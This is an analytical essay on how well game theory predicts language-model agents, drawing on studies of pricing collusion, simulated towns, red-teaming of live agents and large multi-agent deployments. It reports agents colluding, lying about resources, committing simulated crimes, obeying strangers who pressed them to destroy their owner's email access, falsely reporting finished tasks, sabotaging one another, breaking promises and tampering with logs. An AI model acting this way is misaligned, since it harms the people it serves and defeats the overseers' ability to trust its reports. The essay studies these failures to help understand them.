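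In theory, sellers who care less about the future collude less, and Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners mostly behaved that way. Fish and colleagues tested this with language models by adding to the undercutting prompt that sooner profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. The instruction didn't specify how strongly to prefer sooner profit, so a stronger version might have had an effect. But a regulator couldn't assume that language models told to be impatient will collude less, as the theory predicts.

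In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. Average profit was 27.2, or 43 per cent on the same measure, and the median was 60 per cent. The newer model still priced well above the competitive level, though it earned less than GPT-4 had. Sellers can also limit competition without directly changing prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which firms run by language models, each selling several goods, divided the markets between them without exchanging messages, each specialising in its own.

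## Do the models hold in realistic tasks and in deployment?

Simple games predict some of what language-model agents do in realistic tasks. For example, agents overload a shared system when each gains by using it more. But many of the failures researchers have recorded come from things a payoff table leaves out, such as who may give an agent orders. In more realistic settings, it is also harder to tell what each agent was trying to achieve, and therefore which game it was playing.

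### Games told as realistic stories

The smallest step away from an abstract game is to keep its payoffs and add a story. *GT-HarmBench* did this with entries from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could do harm. It used GPT-5.1 to select, from 1,612 entries, those that involve several parties making strategic choices. GPT-5.1 selected 604 and matched each with all the games, from a list of six, that could plausibly describe it. The six are the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt, the Battle of the Sexes, the plain coordination game, Chicken and No Conflict. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. In No Conflict, the choice that is best for each player is also best for the pair.

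GPT-5.1 then wrote a story for each of the 1,816 pairs of risk and game, and graded the stories for realism and fit with the game. The 1,535 stories that passed made up the test. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister has to choose between limiting autonomous weapons and racing ahead, while a rival state faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to race.

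The table shows how often two copies of a model reached the outcome with the highest total payoff, across 15 models.

| Game | Scenarios | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2% and 98% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36% and 92% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 20% and 85% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | 50% and 92% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 47% | 23% and 68% |
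| No Conflict | 28 | 100% | 96% and 100% |

The overall average was 61 per cent, and it was about 6 points lower when different models played each other. Results varied widely between models. The standard prediction for the Prisoner's Dilemma, that everyone defects, is nearly right for Grok 4.1 Fast (2 per cent) and DeepSeek V3.2 (8 per cent) but wrong for Claude Opus 4.5 (98 per cent). The Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 10 and 7, as in the earlier example, has an equilibrium in which each player picks its own favourite with probability 10/17, and the two then match 48 per cent of the time. The models' average was close to this, at 47 per cent, but few individual models were.

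Comparing two of the games gives a sharper test. A self-interested player should cooperate more in stag hunts, where cooperating is in its interest if it trusts its partner to cooperate, than in single-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Nine of the 15 models did. Five cooperated less in stag hunts, including Claude Opus 4.5 (which cooperated 70 per cent of the time in stag hunts and 98 per cent in Prisoner's Dilemmas) and GPT-5.2 (31 and 59 per cent).

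An agent that cares equally about both players' payoffs could behave like this. With the payoffs used earlier, it would always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the stag hunt, however, hunting the stag alone lowers the pair's total payoff from 6 to 3, while joining a partner who hunts it raises the total from 3 to 8. Such an agent should hunt the stag only if it thinks its partner is at least 3/8 likely to do the same. The toy model may therefore still work for these five AI models, but with payoffs that differ from the ones in the story. The stories for the two games also describe different risks, which could explain part of the gap.

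With explicit payoffs, copies of a model chose the same option 85 per cent of the time, partly by picking whichever option was listed first. Shuffling the options lowered the rate by 10.5 percentage points. Agents from two different companies can seldom rely on list order to coordinate, because they will rarely see the same options in the same order.

The researchers also tried to improve the outcomes by adding a paragraph about messages, contracts, penalties, side payments or a trusted mediator. Across six models, the paragraph about a mediator raised the rate of socially best choices by 31 points, while the one about contracts raised it by only 3. No mediator or contract existed, so the results show how models respond to a description of one. Advice doesn't change the payoffs in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, so any extra cooperation there would come from a habit of following recommendations.

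In Chicken, contracts and messages backfired. Mutual crashes rose from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with messages, because models that expected the other driver to swerve often went straight. The game predicts this, since going straight is the best response to a driver who swerves.

Stories add stakes, roles and ordinary language, but the experimenter can no longer be sure which payoffs the model is responding to. A story about weapons also raises legal and moral questions that the payoffs don't include. And the test can't show whether real risks have the structure of these games, because GPT-5.1 wrote every story to fit one game and rejected those that a reader could confuse with another. Before that step, each risk had matched three of the six games on average.

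### A simulated town

A scenario described in a prompt usually ends after one choice, but *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents for 15 days each. In four towns, all the agents used the same language model, with a different model in each town. The fifth town mixed all four models. The agents had more than 120 tools, kept diaries, read real news and could pass laws with 70 per cent of the vote. They died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception.

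| Language model | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Many, at a steady rate | Moderate |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (within four days) | 183 | Little |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | None |
| All four | 3 | 237 | The most votes, roughly 55% in favour |

The count for Grok comes from Fortune (2026). Crimes here are punches, thefts and arson.

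A simple game would have predicted some of what happened. Agents in four of the five towns told others that they had no credits and were about to shut down, when the ledger showed that they had credits. If a plea carries no penalty and sometimes brings in a credit, a self-interested agent will plead poverty whether or not it is poor. Claude's town, which had no crimes, had the most confirmed lies of this kind, with 18. Grok's agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but across all the towns only two vote deals and no bribes were completed. That also fits a simple game, because whoever acts second gains by not delivering when nobody can enforce the deal.

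A game with fixed players cannot represent some other events. In the mixed town, the agents approved the creation of a new member called Lux, but Lux never appeared. They still adopted a welcome protocol for Lux and published a letter explaining how its arrival would change everything.

The extinction of the GPT-5-mini agents is harder to classify. It looks more like incompetence than the free riding that can cause collapse in a public goods game, when everyone waits for others to contribute. Only about a fifth of the standard tools were ever used by three or more of the agents, and no agent voted.

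Akkil and colleagues conclude from the mixed town that an agent's good behaviour depends partly on the other agents around it. This is plausible, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. Grok's agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Claude's rate rose from zero to 0.04 per cent, but that increase comes from three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by one agent. The mixed town had only two or three agents per model, and agents with the same model behaved very differently. Two of the three Gemini agents together committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes, and the third committed three.

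One early theft in a shared town can influence everything that follows, so a run of ten agents over 15 days is closer to one observation than to thousands. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and report that the general outcome was consistent, but their figures come from one run of each. They acknowledge this, and add that they used cheaper models rather than each company's best, and that counts of votes and crimes are imperfect measures of governance and order. Their automatic lie detector was also unreliable, and they could confirm 12 of its 28 flags in the mixed town. The towns' design also matters, because the agents had ready-made commands to punch, steal and burn.

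The makers also think the crimes arose because the models had ample time to develop distinct personalities, according to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. Their own data suggest otherwise. If crime had developed slowly, its rate should have climbed, but Gemini's agents committed crimes at a nearly constant rate throughout, and Grok's town ended in four days. The claim that early behaviour predicts a town's fate is more promising, though nobody has yet tested it by forecasting the fate of new towns.

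### A live laboratory

Agents in a simulated town can at least tell who the other residents are. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents real email accounts, a chat server, files and control of their own virtual machines. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

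In the first of eleven case studies, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret from its owner. Ash revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, and the researcher then pressed it to delete the email that contained the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after the researcher twice approved resetting its email account, it did so and lost access to its mail. In other cases, agents obeyed strangers, accepted false identities and reported that they had finished tasks when they had not.

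A modeller who wrote Ash's case as a game would have to give Ash a payoff, which depends on whose wishes count. Destroying the owner's email access is a terrible move if Ash serves its owner, but at least understandable if it serves whoever is talking to it. The failure was that nothing established whose wishes Ash should follow. A payoff table also assumes that players know what their actions do, but an agent that wrongly reports success does not know this.

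Game theory can model some doubts about identity. Suppose an agent gets a request from someone who claims to be its owner, and obeying is worth 1 if the claim is true and −10 if it is false. The agent should obey only if it is at least 10/11 (about 91 per cent) sure. But this calculation assumes the agent has considered that the sender might be an impostor, so it doesn't describe an agent that simply trusts the displayed name.

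One of the observed failures, the spread of unsafe practices from agent to agent, resembles the copying in simple group models. To test such a model, researchers would need to know how often an agent met a bad practice and did not copy it, but Shapira and colleagues did not set out to estimate failure rates. They argue, correctly, that a single counterexample is enough to prove a vulnerability, so their cases, like a possibility proof in a toy model, show that a failure can happen. They also let outsiders talk to the agents, against the software's security advice. People prompted most of the agents' actions, so the study is more informative about how agents interact with people than about how they interact with each other.

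### Agents at work

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents do something close to ordinary work. In one, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. This is a form of the public goods problem, and a simple game predicts it. Each agent benefits from making more requests, whatever the others do, until the system is useless to all of them.

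Another finding challenges the assumption in many group models that agents make mistakes independently. In one early experiment, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their copy of the code. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. If each of 30 agents has an independent 10 per cent chance of making a bad choice, the chance that more than half do so at once is less than one in a hundred million, but it rises to 10 per cent if they all make the same choice. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models.

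Evidence is mixed for models in which agents average their opinions. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held private facts that together pointed to the right one. If every agent starts out favouring the wrong option, averaging their opinions can never produce the right one. Groups of agents from most AI models usually failed, with a majority choosing the right option in only 17 to 36 per cent of 400 runs. But groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85 per cent of the time, so their discussions must have brought out facts and not just averaged opinions.

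One experiment gave three copies of a model conflicting tasks. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another. Each model had 120 four-hour runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or never settled, while 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

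Chicken, also called the Hawk-Dove game, captures part of this, because only one language can win, a fight damages everyone's work, and some agents back down. But it leaves out that the agents didn't know at first that there were other players, and then mistook conflicting instructions for hostility. The agents also invented moves that the game doesn't include. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a speed contest between the languages, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. A modeller could add "propose a contest" to the list of choices, but probably only after seeing agents do it.

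Realistic work also makes it harder to isolate the effect of interaction. When 45 cooperating agents searched software for security flaws, they found 266, while agents working separately found 21. But the cooperating agents used about four times as much text and could choose where to search. Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient when it counted only flaws in the code that the separate agents had searched.

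Team structure can matter even when agents have no reason to compete. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) describes a simulated lending task from another Anthropic study. On scales from 0 to 1, a single Opus 4.1 agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while a team of Opus 4.1 agents scored 0.8 and 0.35. Agents with narrow duties sometimes overlooked the wider ethical goal, and some continued without acting on a colleague's objections. A game could represent this only if the modeller included each agent's duty in that agent's payoff. The gap was smaller with Opus 4.5 on a set of similar tasks.

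### Agents that gave up their own chances

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began to collaborate on their own initiative, including on activities outside their tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that some of the agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of success because the results could help the group. A self-interested player in the Prisoner's Dilemma or the public goods game would not do this.

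However, it is unclear how much these agents thought they were giving up. Agents acting as recruiters often approached agents that had little of their working budget left. One recruiter told an agent that it had no score to lose, while its result could save hundreds of others. Many agents believed they had already disqualified themselves, though as far as METR could tell, they had not.

A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose an agent thinks it has a chance *v* of completing its own task, and that the experiment would raise the chances of *N* other agents by *d* each. If it values each of their successes at *w* times its own, it should volunteer when

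*wNd* > *v*.

With 300 other agents and a gain of one percentage point each, the condition is 3*w* > *v*. To meet it, an agent with a 30 per cent chance of success would have to value another agent's success at more than a tenth of its own. An agent that thinks it has no chance needs only very slight concern for the others, or a mild tendency to do as it is told. The same sacrifice could therefore reflect anything from strong solidarity to almost none.

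In i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026), the sociology researcher Or Rubin offers three hypotheses: models trained to be agreeable give in to pressure, they imitate the self-sacrifice in human writing, or their training rewarded the success of a group. Laboratory games suggest a fourth, that agents expect similar agents to choose as they do. An experimenter could separate some of these by giving agents the same opportunity for sacrifice with and without pressure from other agents, and when their own prospects are good or bad.

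### Inferring a game from a log

A log of what agents did in deployment rarely settles whether a toy model is valid, because the payoffs are usually unknown, as they were for the sacrifices. A company might tell an agent to "finish the migration" without saying how much it matters if a colleague's program breaks, and the agent may be wrong about how its work will be judged.

Incidents are also a selected sample. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR analysed only those that joined the collaboration. The agents that looked for help usually had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so many agents in the sample had little to lose. The logs also lacked a small part of the activity, and agents had tampered in small ways with about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the logs.

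Even a complete log of an interaction fits several games. Suppose two coding agents keep undoing each other's changes. Each could push ahead or hold back, so there are four possible outcomes, which each agent could rank in 24 ways. If we assume that each responded as well as it could to what the other did, we learn only that each would rather both push ahead than be the only one to hold back. That leaves 12 of the 24 rankings for each agent, including those of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt. If the agents may also have misjudged each other, Chicken fits too, since each might have pushed ahead expecting the other to hold back.

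What distinguishes the games is how an agent would respond to choices that the other did *not* make:

| Game | Best response if the other holds back | Best response if the other pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Push ahead | Push ahead |
| Stag hunt | Hold back | Push ahead |
| Chicken | Push ahead | Hold back |
| No Conflict | Hold back | Hold back |

An investigator who has a saved copy of the agents can test which game they are playing by restarting them just before the clash. In some runs, the investigator gives one agent convincing evidence that the other will hold back, and in others that it will push ahead. This matters because a promise to hold back should end the conflict in a stag hunt but would make it worse in Chicken, as it did in *GT-HarmBench*.

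This method can't distinguish Chicken from the Battle of the Sexes if "push ahead" means insisting on one's own favourite, because both games then give the same pattern. The investigator would also need to know whether both agents would be happy if both gave way. An agent that holds back in every case may also be acting from habit rather than because of any payoff.

### Data that would help

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, sets out five criteria for environments in which to study groups of agents:

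- They should hold a realistic number of agents with suitably varied tools and knowledge.
- They should capture the behaviour of leading AI agents, not a coarse abstraction of it.
- They should make clear in which conditions of real use their results deserve trust.
- They should let researchers study dangerous group behaviour without letting it escape.
- They should be reproducible, so that researchers can compare methods.

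These goals conflict. Leading models are expensive to run in large numbers, so the Cooperative AI Foundation suggests using smaller models trained to imitate them. These imitators are a richer version of the surrogates described earlier, and they need the same check of whether a group of them behaves like a group of the originals. Reproducibility depends partly on whether companies keep their models available. *GT-HarmBench* repeated its runs with 13 models instead of 15 because the providers had withdrawn the other two.

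The criterion about real use is the hardest to meet. The Cooperative AI Foundation also asks for methods that use deployment data to design testbeds and check their external validity. To be useful for this, a deployment record would have to include the agents' full instructions and what they could see of one another. This information helps to establish who the players are and what their payoffs are. The record would have to cover uneventful runs as well as incidents. The study of German petrol stations, for example, could compare margins with and without pricing software because it had data on both. The record would also need saved states from which investigators can restart the agents. Researchers could then fit a toy model to some deployments and use it to predict others, as they do with laboratory data.

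Companies could also run their own experiments. For example, a company that uses coding agents in several hundred shared projects could randomly pick half of the projects and tell the agents there who else is working on the project and what instructions the others have. If clashes happen because agents mistake one another's work for sabotage, they should become rarer in those projects. If they happen because the agents stick to incompatible instructions, they should be about as common as before.

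## Will findings about present agents hold for later ones?

Language models may cooperate only because they are poor strategists, as Cecilia Tilli warned in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*. If so, we can learn little about more advanced agents from how current models play the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that hasn't noticed that defecting scores higher looks the same as one that has noticed and still cooperates, but the first would probably start to defect if it became a better strategist. More complex games don't solve this problem, because they make it harder to separate willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability.

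### From properties to outcomes

Tilli suggests that researchers first learn how a property affects what happens when agents interact, then measure how much of that property a particular agent has. The proposed properties cover an agent's motives, its understanding of itself and others, its communication and commitments, its response to social norms, and its strategic skill. Because researchers can test each property in many small tasks, the results should depend less on the wording of any one task.

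One property on the list is keeping commitments even when breaking them would be better for the agent. For the first step, suppose two agents promise to cooperate in the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, and each keeps its promise with probability *k*. Each then earns 1 + 3*k* − *k*² on average, which rises from 1 when neither keeps its promise to 3 when both do. But an agent that always keeps its promises gets 0 with a partner that never does. In the stag hunt, where a joint stag is worth 4 to each agent and a hare 3, hunting stag is the better choice if the partner keeps its promise to join more than three quarters of the time. The property therefore helps the pair in both games, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it can hurt the agent that has it.

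Experiments with binding agreements support the first step. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a comparison in which six language models played the same games under different rules. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (full cooperation), they averaged 0.072 with no extra rules and 0.801 when they could sign contracts that moved payoffs between them. This shows that reliable commitments can increase cooperation, but not how agents behave when only their own reliability holds them to a promise.

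For the second step, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games. Each model was told what it and the other players had publicly promised to do, then chose its action in private. The models broke 56.6 per cent of the promises. Some of these breaches hurt nobody, so the researchers also sorted them by who gained and who lost. When a model could gain without harming the group, it broke its promise in that way 72.9 per cent of the time. When it could gain only by harming the group, it did so 38.4 per cent of the time. This second case is closer to what Tilli wants to measure, but the models hadn't chosen the promises and may not have treated them as their own.

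### Properties that change with the game and the partner

In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let groups of five agents make their own announcements over ten rounds. Every model broke its promises more often in some games than in others. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in one game and 62 per cent in another, and GPT-5.2 broke between 15 and 97 per cent, depending on the game.

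Similar rates of promise-breaking also led to different outcomes. In the Diner's Dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke 97 per cent of their promises by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one, and earned 2.00 each. Groups of Llama 4 Maverick agents broke 98 per cent by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one, and earned 2.99.

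Results also depended on which models played together. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82, while the others averaged 2.37. Llama seemed to treat the others' announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 did not. When GPT-5.2 and Claude played together, both broke about 90 per cent of their promises in the first round and almost none a few rounds later. No agent's payoff improved, because they had been ordering expensive meals all along and had only begun to announce them.

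A property can also be badly defined. A person can release an agent from a promise made to them, so an agent that keeps the promise anyway is making a mistake. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that smaller models tend to make this mistake, while larger models, or those that reason first, drop a promise when anyone tells them to. A test that only counted kept promises would rate the smaller models as more trustworthy.

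The effect of a longer memory also depends on the agent's other properties. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when it could see one earlier round, but in only 25 per cent when it could see 80. Three other models cooperated almost every time, however many earlier rounds they could see.

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to separate agents' willingness to cooperate from their skill. Ten copies of a model needed information from one another to finish tasks, and they lost nothing by sharing it. In one version, software made all the requests, so the agents mainly had to share. In another, software answered all the requests, so the agents only had to ask and hand in finished work. The table shows their results as a proportion of what perfect play would achieve.

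| Model | Normal version | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed to ask for what it needed or to hand in its work, while o3 mostly failed to share. Results from the normal version alone would suggest that the two models have a similar problem. Tilli hopes to draw distinctions of this kind.

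The result for o3-mini is harder to explain. If automation only removed mistakes in asking, its score should have stayed the same or risen, but it fell from 50 to 17 per cent. In the normal version, it had answered 95 per cent of requests. Perhaps it shares less when requests arrive in large numbers, in which case even its willingness to share would depend on the conditions.

The later workshop paper, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, allows for some of this by adding "interactive" properties, which appear only in relation to other agents. Measuring these could take a lot of work. If a group can include copies of the same model, twenty models can form 210 pairs but 42,504 groups of five. The approach will save work only if measurements on single agents and pairs are enough to predict how larger groups behave. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks* warns that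 some groups may develop goals or abilities that nobody could predict from their members.

Tilli therefore keeps simulations as a way to check predictions made from agents' properties. For example, a researcher could measure how often each model keeps promises and how far it trusts announcements, predict the payoffs in a mixed group, and then simulate the group. If the prediction fails, the list of properties is incomplete.

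### The case for rational models

Some researchers expect idealised models to become more accurate as AI improves. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI research as trying to build *machina economicus*, an artificial version of the perfectly rational agent in economics. *AI Plays?* (2025) suggests that traditional game theory suits highly rational AI agents better than it suits people. On this view, game theory predicts present agents' behaviour poorly because they reason badly, and its predictions will improve as their reasoning does.

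Tilli's worry is partly the same. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, an older work on AI theory, points out that agents with unlimited reasoning power must defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma of known length. If present agents cooperate only because their reasoning is limited, both sides should expect that cooperation to disappear.

Rational models fit only agents with consistent preferences. Consistency requires, for example, that an agent that values one outcome at 10 and another at 4 values an even chance of either at 7. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger language models came closer to meeting this requirement. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the ones they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models were less likely to prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A (a correlation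 of −0.67). The evidence is weaker for occupational tasks, where the correlation was −0.25 after the researchers removed models that chose largely by the order of the options. A correlation that small could be due to chance.

Harder tests give less favourable results. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable. A consistent model should never choose a better version of an outcome less often than a worse one. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74 per cent of these tests and the larger GPT-5.4 only 59 per cent. Reasoning raised the pass rate at every model size, from 25 to 58 per cent for the smallest.

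Consistent preferences may also fail to guide behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven AI models' choices predicted 94 per cent of their other choices, yet the preferences did not work as incentives. This is a serious problem for any toy model that predicts behaviour from payoffs.

The difficulty of the task also matters. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked AI models the same questions many times and measured how much of their error came from inconsistency rather than from repeating the same mistake. Within one family of models, larger versions made more consistent errors on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent ones on the hardest. A payoff table is an easy problem for a modern AI model, so toy models that assume rational agents may come to fit behavior in laboratory games well but still fit behavior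 on long, difficult tasks badly.

The evidence on cooperation is mixed. Tewolde reports that recent models consistently defected in single-round dilemmas, as theory predicts, and that only the older GPT-4o sometimes cooperated. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always cooperated in the single-round Prisoner's Dilemmas of *GT-HarmBench*. The models Affonso tested also differed much more in how often they cooperated than in how they played coordination games. If better reasoning pushed every model towards the same behaviour, cooperation rates should be converging too.

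### Why skill does not settle the outcome

Even perfectly rational agents can behave differently, because many games have more than one equilibrium. For example, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a 90 per cent chance of another round, some agents might cooperate until their partner defects and then defect for ever, while the rest always defect. The table gives each type's expected total.

| | Partner cooperates until betrayed | Partner always defects |
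|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates until betrayed** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defects** | 14 | 10 |

If a share *x* of the population belongs to the first type and agents meet at random, the first type earns more when

30*x* + 9(1 − *x*) > 14*x* + 10(1 − *x*), that is, when *x* > 1/17.

A rational agent should cooperate if cooperators make up more than about 6 per cent of the population, and defect otherwise. A more skilful agent would work out what to do faster, but the right choice would still depend on which agents were already there. In Tewolde's comparison, repeated play scored 0.587 when all six models were equally common. The score rose to 0.992 in a calculation where successful models became more common. With too few cooperators at the start, the same process could have led to defection.

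Skill doesn't determine what an agent wants. Two equally rational agents will choose differently in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma if only one cares enough about its partner's payoff to cooperate. Wang and colleagues found preferences that training doesn't obviously explain, such as an aversion to tedious tasks and to work in real estate, so a modeller can't assume that an agent wants what its developer rewarded.

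Both approaches are therefore needed. Once a modeller knows what the agents value and what they expect of one another, game theory can be used to predict how a change in either will affect the outcome. This is Tilli's first step. The second is to find out what the agents value and expect, which will still be necessary even if agents become more rational.

### Predicting the next generation

Researchers can test whether findings last by fitting a model to older agents and using it to predict newer ones. Testing on new scenarios with the same agents isn't enough. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's transfer error by how well it predicts data from a new domain, such as a different group of people. For data on how people value gambles, flexible machine-learning programs predicted better than economic models within a domain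 but worse across domains. A toy model might similarly predict later agents better than a flexible program does, even if it predicts present agents less well, but this would need to be tested.

Affonso's figures allow a small test of two ways to predict how often a new model will cooperate. One is to assume it will cooperate as often as its predecessor. The obvious alternative is to guess 37 per cent for every model, roughly how often people cooperate in single-round experiments. All the models in this table faced the same pool of partners.

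| New model | Predecessor's rate | Actual rate | Error from using predecessor | Error from guessing 37% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 50.3% | 38.5% | 11.8 points | 1.5 points |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.5% | 6.3% | 32.2 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.3% | 28.5% | 20.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.5% | 56.8% | 28.3 | 19.8 |
| Average | | | 23.1 | 15.1 |

In all four cases, a constant guess predicted the new model's rate better than its predecessor's rate did. Four cases are too few for a general conclusion, but a forecaster who claims to predict new models from old ones should at least beat both methods.

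A full test would also show why a forecast got worse. Suppose an equation fitted to older agents is off by 8 points on new scenarios with those agents and by 20 points on newer agents. If refitting it to the newer agents cuts the error to 9, the equation still works and only its fitted values are out of date. If the error falls only to 19, the equation has failed. El and colleagues refitted their magnet equation before testing it on newer models, so they measured only the error after refitting.

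Andrews and colleagues also give a method for calculating how large transfer errors are likely to be, but its guarantee assumes that the domains are independent draws from the same source. Generations of AI models aren't, since developers build each one partly in response to the last. Researchers should therefore fit their toy models only to earlier AI models, publish their forecasts before the next release, and repeat this over several generations and companies. They should also forecast how agents will respond to changes, for example whether cooperation will fall when another round becomes less likely. Such responses might carry over to new AI models even when the overall rate of cooperation does not.
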